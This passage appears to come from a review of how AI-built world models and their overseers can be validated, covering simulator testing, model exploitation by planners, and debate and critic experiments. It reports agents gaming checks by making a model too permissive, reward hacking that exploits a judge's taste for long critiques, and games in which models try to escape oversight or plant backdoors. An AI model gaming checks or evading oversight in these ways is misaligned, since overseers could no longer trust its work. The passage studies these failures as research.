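With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the chance of missing the rule is about 36%, and with 200 games it falls to 0.6%. But if a rule appears in only one random game in a million, a test of 10,000 games will miss it 99% of the time.

In 9 of 20 attempts, the simulator passed the test with 100% accuracy. A planner using one of these simulators then scored only 34.5% against an equally powerful planner using the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both used the true rules. None of the simulators passed when the sample contained the missing rule. The language model translated the rules it was given, but showing it more examples did not lead it to work out the missing rule and repair the simulator.

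Choosing better tests can help more than running more of them. Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, and a deliberately faulty model of it that passed all 8,156 checks from random play but lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner produced four mismatches, which exposed the fault. In an open domain, the equivalent test would often mean carrying out actions that nobody has certified yet. *Agent2World* (2025) also supports testing models in use. It reports that methods with almost equal accuracy, 0.917 and 0.914, produced simulators that clearly differed in their value for planning. Neural simulators learned from data can have the same weakness.

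### Models of real software

Feedback has worked best where the modelled system is a program. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write formal models of 48 real software systems, including databases and network software. The agents record what a system does when it runs and repair the model until it can reproduce the recordings.

An agent can cheat at this by making the model too permissive. One of the systems keeps identical logs on several servers. To reproduce a recording, an agent changed the model so that a server overwrote the end of its log whenever a certain message arrived. The recording then replayed correctly, but in the model a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Replaying recordings tests only whether the model allows what really happens. A second check, for models that allow too much, exposed the error by searching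 the model's possible states for violations of known rules, such as the rule that committed entries must agree.

Agents also write many of the rules, and they revised some rules for 36 of the 48 systems. For one network system, an agent assumed that two gateways are never both on standby. Reaching a correct rule took four rounds of counterexamples, each of which was legitimate behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues scored the models of five systems, using invariants people wrote for the purpose. Conformance measures how well a model reproduces the recorded behaviour. The overall score also covers syntax, whether the model runs and whether it satisfies the invariants.

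| Language model and method | Conformance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 70% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with standard modelling tools | 75% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the full feedback process | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full feedback process | 90% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the full feedback process | 51% | 47% |

Both feedback and a stronger language model helped a great deal. A year earlier, *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on Etcd Raft, a program that keeps copies of data in agreement, and the best conformance was 15%. The two studies used different systems, so the comparison is rough, but newer models seem to be narrowing the gap for software.

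The evidence on faithfulness to a written description is less encouraging. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, had more exact matches on the games than any of the newer models. But Djaffal and colleagues switched off the language models' reasoning, so their results probably understate what the newer ones can do.

Software is also unusually easy to model, because people can rerun a program, record its internal state and force rare events to happen, whereas they cannot rerun a blackout in this way. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports exact predictions on all 24 test runs in three artificial worlds, but limits its method to domains that people can specify.

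### Testing a specification against what its author meant

The safety specification needs checking too. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], they might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses that term for translating such requests into specifications that a computer can check, and points out that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that specifications should read almost like ordinary language, so that users can check them.

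Experts can miss errors in a specification when they only read it. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. It allowed an element in the result only if the element appeared in both lists, and it allowed no repeats. Lahiri describes an automatic test that starts from a correct example and alters the output. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. The specification accepts 2, 3 and rejects 2, 5, but it also accepts 2 alone and an empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" fixes this.

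A system called TiCoder shows such examples to the user. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks whether a particular output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to recognise the answers they wanted, without writing a specification.

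These questions work because users are the authority on what they want. But a world model makes factual claims, such as whether a line overheats at 620 amps, and users can be confident about those and still be wrong. Even for a specification, people can answer only about outcomes they understand. A developer can say whether a list should contain the number 2 twice, but a doctor might have no idea whether a particular change in 40 protein levels should count as harm.

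## Experiments on learned simulators that predict well and fail in use

People can at least read a simulator that a language model writes as a program. A neural network trained on data to simulate something consists of millions of numbers, so people mostly judge it by comparing its predictions with what happens. Researchers have tested how much that comparison establishes, using worlds simple enough that they already know how those worlds work.

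### A taxi model and its map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The networks had to predict the next move and were not given the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

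The networks did extremely well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

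Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. On this test, where the true map scores 1, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. They also drew the map that the third network's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

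Finally, they added detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal move. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | Detours at 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

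Someone who tested only ordinary rides would have seen no difference between the first network and the third.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the third network does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited that activity to move the taxi elsewhere, the network usually chose the right move for the new position. Its errors came from losing track of the taxi's position, especially when a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map.

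This corrects the 2024 conclusion for one network, but the prediction test is still inadequate, since a network with a good map can still fail by losing track of its position. The network trained on shortest routes also seems to have an internal map as poor as its navigation. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the same reading test, and the network completed none of the rides in a harsh detour test, compared with 63.1% for the random-route network. A smaller network trained on random routes completed 77.5%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that makes a network predict its own next internal state. Adding this method to the smaller network's training raised its completion rate only to 78.5%.

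Looking inside a network is an alternative to testing its predictions, and here researchers used it to find which part had failed. But Beckmann and colleagues needed a street map of Manhattan for comparison, just as the tests of written games needed a reference model.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

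F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct forces, had it predict forces for other solar systems, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance entirely. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause the failure.

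In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and gave the network only the two latest positions, which are all Newton's mechanics needs. They could then read the forces from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When they gave the network 100 positions, it instead mostly fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued the curve.

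The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because a long record averages out noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore choose the one that represents forces less well. That would do no harm for an undisturbed planet, but a spacecraft that fired its engine would leave its old ellipse while still obeying the law of gravitation.

A world model used for certification is always in the same position as the spacecraft, because it has to predict the effects of an action. Zou (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but assurance requires knowing how safety changes when visibility gets worse.

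### An agent trained inside its own simulator

Model errors do more harm when a planner or a learning agent searches the model for good actions. The search can find behaviour that does well in the model only because the model is wrong, which is called model exploitation.

The classic case is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point per time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a network to simulate the game, and then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. In early runs, the agent found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

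Their fix was to make the simulation more random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in what happens next.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, and the agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse than that. Their high scores in the learned game came only partly from tricks the agents had found. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any behaviour would have scored well. At higher temperatures, a trick that depends on a precise flaw works less reliably, and the agent has to learn to dodge. Too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn anything from.

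Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was the best setting by testing the agents in the real game. If they had chosen by the score in the learned game, they would have picked 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game.

### How a search selects the model's errors

Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous but the model wrongly rates it safe and very attractive. People test the model on 100 random plans. The chance that they miss every such plan is

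0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so they will probably find nothing wrong. A planner then searches 10,000 plans. The chance that it meets none of the dangerous ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and on average it meets ten.

Whether it chooses one depends on the other plans. Suppose it has found exactly ten and picks at random among the highest-rated plans.

| Sound plans with the same top rating | Chance of choosing a dangerous plan |
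|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

The random tests estimate a danger of 0.1%, which is correct for a random plan but can be wrong by a factor of up to 1,000 for the plan the system carries out. The error is largest on hard tasks, where few of the sound plans look good.

More random tests help, but a larger search requires more of them. About 3,000 tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the dangerous plans. A search over a million plans would probably also reach errors that affect one plan in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 tests for the same chance of finding one of those. Even this estimate favours the testers, because it assumes the planner samples at random. Most planners move towards plans the model rates highly, so they can reach the ones it overrates much sooner.

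Real errors can also cluster where they do the most damage. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) compared imagined and real play in 26 Atari games for three families of world models. Errors in the predicted total reward were concentrated at moments when the player gains a reward or the game ends. A measure that averages over every frame gives these moments very little weight.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem generally, calling a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. If policies can change over time in any way, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of all policies exactly matches the true ranking or one of the two rankings is a complete tie.

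This theorem is less damaging to certification than it seems, because the misranked pair may differ by a trivial amount and a certifier doesn't have to rank plans at all. A certifier using a sound overapproximation can rate a good plan below a mediocre one and still never pass an unsafe plan. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur, which gives some support to Ammann's case for short-horizon guarantees.

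### Longer searches, worse plans

Current world models show the same effect. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied three published models that predict the results of actions from camera images. In one task, a simulated agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per problem. After each round, it keeps the 30 with the best predicted results and tries similar ones in the next.

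Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round. With one of the models, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. The planner solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

By round 20, the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's mistakes. After 10 rounds, when one candidate plan looked better than another, on average 85% of the predicted difference was real. After 20 rounds, only 44% was real.

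The cause was a simple mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the model learned both. Its error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same mistake. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, success rose to 82%. It is encouraging that people could understand and repair the fault, as the engineers did after the 1996 blackout, but the researchers found it by tracing plans that had failed.

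Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at an earlier point, while the other six lost at most 8%. Prediction error was a poor guide to which combinations lost many problems. In one case, a technical correction cut a model's error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

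*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a similar decline when the learned part is the score that the planner maximises. Harder search lowered the true reward on all but one task, and scorers trained on 300 human labels failed quickest. The result also matters for safety specifications if people teach a system what harm is by labelling examples.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predictions were too optimistic, but by nearly the same amount, and the stronger optimiser showed no sign of exploiting the model more. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It suggests the gaps were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

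Replanning lets a system correct its course, but it does not reliably prevent failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes when it never checked the real outcome, and in 30% when it checked and replanned after every step. Replanning also helps only if the system can still recover from its first mistake.

### Remedies and what they assume

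Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the task with the door.

| Remedy | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Penalise plans that don't match their own predictions | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The fourth remedy, their own, adds a small network that infers which actions would have produced the predicted future. The planner then lowers a plan's score if its actions differ from the inferred ones. This needs no new data from the world, which makes it attractive for certification. It assumes that plans that exploit the model are less consistent with their predictions than sound plans are, which was true in this task. On another task, the check reduced the planner's success rate from 100% to 92%.

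**Testing the chosen plans** addresses the selection effect most directly, because the sample comes from the plans people will use. Tian and colleagues suggest first running the planner on about 50 separate problems. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) goes further and retrains the model on what really happens along the paths the planner chooses.

Fifty chosen plans without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb for error rates. The result also holds only for the planner tested. In the door task, doubling the length of the search cut success from 39% to 28%, so a more capable planner needs a new test. Someone also has to carry out uncertified plans, so people can't use the test on a new virus, and has to recognise a bad result, so the test would miss the copied diamond in the SmartVault.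 A more accurate simulator could replace the real world, as it does in these robot experiments, but people would then have to validate that simulator.

**Ensembles** are groups of models that researchers train separately on the same task. When the models disagree about a plan, the training data probably don't determine the answer, and the planner can avoid that plan. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of wrongly rating a certain plan safe. The probability that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the errors have a single cause. That cause could be mistakes in shared training data or the use of one AI system to build all five models.

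**Pessimism** lowers a plan's score according to how uncertain the model is about it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, list a method of this kind among the main defences against errors in a model's dynamics. In its simplest form,

adjusted score = predicted score − λ × uncertainty

where people choose λ. With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted score of 100 and an uncertainty of 15 gets 85, and it loses to a duller plan with a predicted score of 92 and an uncertainty of 3, which gets 89.

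Pessimism can in principle eliminate the selection effect. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, no plan can turn out worse than its adjusted score, however many plans the search examines. This applies sound overapproximation to scores and has the same weakness, because someone must establish that the penalty is large enough for every plan the search might reach, including plans unlike anything in the data.

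Measures of unfamiliarity don't provide that assurance. Tian and colleagues tried several that score a plan by its predicted future. On the door task, the best scored 0.56 at telling failed plans from successful ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The planner had searched for plans whose predicted endings reached the goal, so those endings looked ordinary. All but one of the failed plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real camera image, so a penalty on unfamiliar endings would have had almost no effect on them.

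## Experiments with judges weaker than the systems they judge

Every remedy for a flawed simulator still requires someone to decide whether the simulator is right. If the simulator is superhuman, that person would know less than the AI system that built it. Researchers have measured how well people and smaller AI models judge work beyond their own abilities, and how much a debate or an AI critic helps.

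### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

In most early experiments, the judge had less information than the debaters. Two debaters had read a text, and a judge who had not read it decided which one was answering a question about it correctly. Judges were more accurate with debate than with advice from a single expert in both *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Results were more mixed in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill.

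People reviewing a world model written as a program would mostly lack skill rather than information, since they could read every equation but might not be able to tell whether it was right. A debater's win from quoting a passage the judge couldn't see is therefore weak evidence that debate would help these reviewers.

### People judging debates between AI models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three short turns. For comparison, some people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the false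 statement about half the time.

| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its final score is less impressive than its improvement. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct after a debate and 39 of 80 after the adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But another group that read debates improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, so debate probably does help modestly.

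Confidence was informative, but not enough for a safety certificate. Among judgements that people made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In panels of AI judges, discussion can do harm. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This suggests that reviewers of a world model should record their verdicts before they confer and should not all have the same training.

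Replacing the people with weaker AI judges is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

Carro and colleagues' judges had no reason to favour either debater, whereas someone reviewing a world model would know that a very capable system wrote it and that it is probably right about most things.

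In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by telling people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In one study, 192 people discussed hard questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly on its own. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when GPT-4 was wrong but did not help overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

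Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. They think a simple strategy may explain much of this: answer when you know, and otherwise copy the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. By guessing the rest, the person alone would score 55%. Copying the model on the rest gives

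0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85

The person and the model together do better than either does alone, even though nobody has evaluated any of the model's answers. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is roughly the case with a superhuman world model.

People can still improve on an AI system's accuracy where its errors differ from theirs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI system 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

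Showing people the evidence the system had found, without its verdict, raised the total to 91.3%. Showing its verdict, reasoning and confidence made people rely on it too much. For a world model, this is a reason to give reviewers the relevant measurements rather than an AI system's opinion of the model. The benefit may not last, because even the evidence stopped helping as people gained practice.

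Dividing the work by confidence also leaves the system's confident errors unreviewed. The published percentages imply that about 125 of its roughly 235 errors were in sentences it was confident about. A certifying model's confident errors are the most dangerous ones, because a cautious operator would already avoid plans that the model is unsure about.

### AI critics

Unlike an assigned opponent, a critic may agree with the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model critiqued each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, compared with hearing only the solver's defence. The score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising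 wrong ones.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the solver gets right alone | Problems the judge gets right alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

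The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge tended to summarise the criticisms instead of checking them. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

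A good critique gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Critics could do the same for a world model by pointing to an equation that is inconsistent with the records of a past blackout. Critiques would be much less useful when exposing the error requires an experiment that nobody can safely run.

Elasky and colleagues did not train the solver to win the judge's approval. If developers train an AI system to write world models that reviewers accept, it may learn to exploit the reviewers' mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the model's answers got worse. When they trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge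 stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without the correct answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. But the stability depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though 150 words leaves little room to explain a subtle flaw in a model of a power grid.

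### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes with the difference in ability. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side trying to escape oversight and the other trying to prevent it. They rated each side's skill with Elo scores, as in chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is

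p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

An overseer that scores 400 points lower in the game therefore wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating general ability to game scores. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each have a 90% chance would all succeed 59% of the time. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps when the gap in general ability is 400 points.

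| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random wins half the time. As the gap between judge and system widens, the estimate for debate settles near 50%, while the estimates for the other methods fall lower.

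Backdoor Code is the closest to reviewing a world model written as a program, but its 10% needs some interpretation. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models. The backdoors were also often obvious to people. The estimates are extrapolated from lines fitted to models available in early 2025, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

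### Reviewing one piece at a time

If nobody can judge a whole model, perhaps many people can each judge a small piece. The research organisation Ought called the general idea factored cognition and asked when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member sees very little of it. Ought (2020) tested this with short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps.

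Judging a claim without its supporting steps was no better than chance. Reviewing the steps separately worked better, because participants noticed implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. This is encouraging, but the arguments were tiny compared with a world model, and the method could distinguish only some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

Larger models also get more false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound pieces, a flawless model with 100 pieces has a 13% chance of passing (0.98¹⁰⁰). The builders could answer each objection and resubmit, but this pressures reviewers to give way.

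An error can also arise when separately approved pieces are combined. Suppose one team approves a generator model that is accurate as long as the grid's frequency stays above 59 hertz, and another approves a demand model that correctly predicts a heat wave could push the frequency down to 58.5. Both teams are right about their own piece, but the combined model is wrong about the heat wave. No published experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers who each see one piece catch such errors.

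If the generator team wrote down its 59-hertz limit, software could catch this error by checking the rest of the model against that limit. It could not check an assumption that nobody had thought to write down, such as the omission of automatic controls in 1996.

### Testing whether the reviewers understand

People can supervise and approve work without understanding it, and their approval then means little. Bodkin and colleagues cite company reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result.

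Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and how the implementation behaves, and be familiar with its main findings. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything.

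The supporting data concern the need for audits, not their effect. In leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This is only indirect evidence that people understand less, because fewer comments could partly mean that the code needed less correction.

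An audit of this kind would suit an AI-written causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues' Level 3 requires domain experts to audit the whole model, and an oral examination could reveal whether the experts had understood it. Such an audit would be much less useful for a black-box simulator, because the proposal doesn't require people to explain the internals of AI models beyond what the industry currently understands. Passing the examination also wouldn't show that the model is true, as the 1996 grid model illustrates.

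### Evidence from questions with known answers

In all the experiments that measured accuracy, the researchers knew the right answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the debate researcher Julian Michael, describes the usual design, called sandwiching. Researchers test whether help can raise non-experts to the level of experts, rather than experts to a superhuman level. Experts can then mark the results.

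Sandwiching can show that a method fails. A success is harder to interpret, because what brings a novice up to an expert's level may not take an expert any further. Researchers also use the known answers to tune their methods. For example, Jain and colleagues had people take over when confidence fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest combined accuracy. Reviewers of a superhuman model would have to set such a threshold without knowing whether it worked.

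Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate and former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, drew a similar conclusion in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought that AI companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. The evidence so far comes from models still below human level in many respects. He said that no current oversight method definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system.

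Irving's main example was the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find. The dishonest debater can challenge the honest one to point out the flaw, knowing that they can't. Beth Barnes discovered the problem in experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions. She found and fixed other weaknesses in the rules, but could not fix this one. Irving, who helped to design prover-estimator debate, said there was still no good solution.

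Experiments with today's models may not reveal the problem. Irving said that debates between these models lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing, though Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could compensate for a weaker judge. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans small experiments and mathematical models to reproduce the obstacles he expects once AI exceeds human level.

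## The record of machine-learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasters cannot know in advance whether a forecast is right, but they find out within days, whether or not anyone understands how it was made. Many forecasters now rely on neural networks whose workings they cannot follow. The best of these networks often predicts hurricane paths more accurately than the best human forecasters. Weather forecasting is therefore the strongest case for validating a model by its results.

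### How a learned forecast works

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather. It learns to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). It forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next, so a five-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 20 predictions.

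Machine-learned forecasts still rely partly on physics. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and use starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system. *WeatherNext 3*, which describes a recent Google DeepMind model, notes that forecasts inherit any biases in such data. The DeepMind model also trains on station and satellite observations.

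Scoring is simple for a hurricane's path. The US National Hurricane Center measures the distance between the forecast position and the position it settles on after the storm. It then compares the error with that of a baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behaviour of past storms:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A skill of zero means that the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a perfect forecast has a skill of 100%.

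### Results in daily use

ECMWF began running its learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

The National Hurricane Center first used such models in real-time operations that year. The table gives average errors in nautical miles for the 2025 Atlantic season, from the center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

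| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official human forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 |

At 72 hours, the DeepMind model had a skill of 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast and 56% for GFS. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts. The official forecasters could consult the DeepMind model, which may partly explain their good results.

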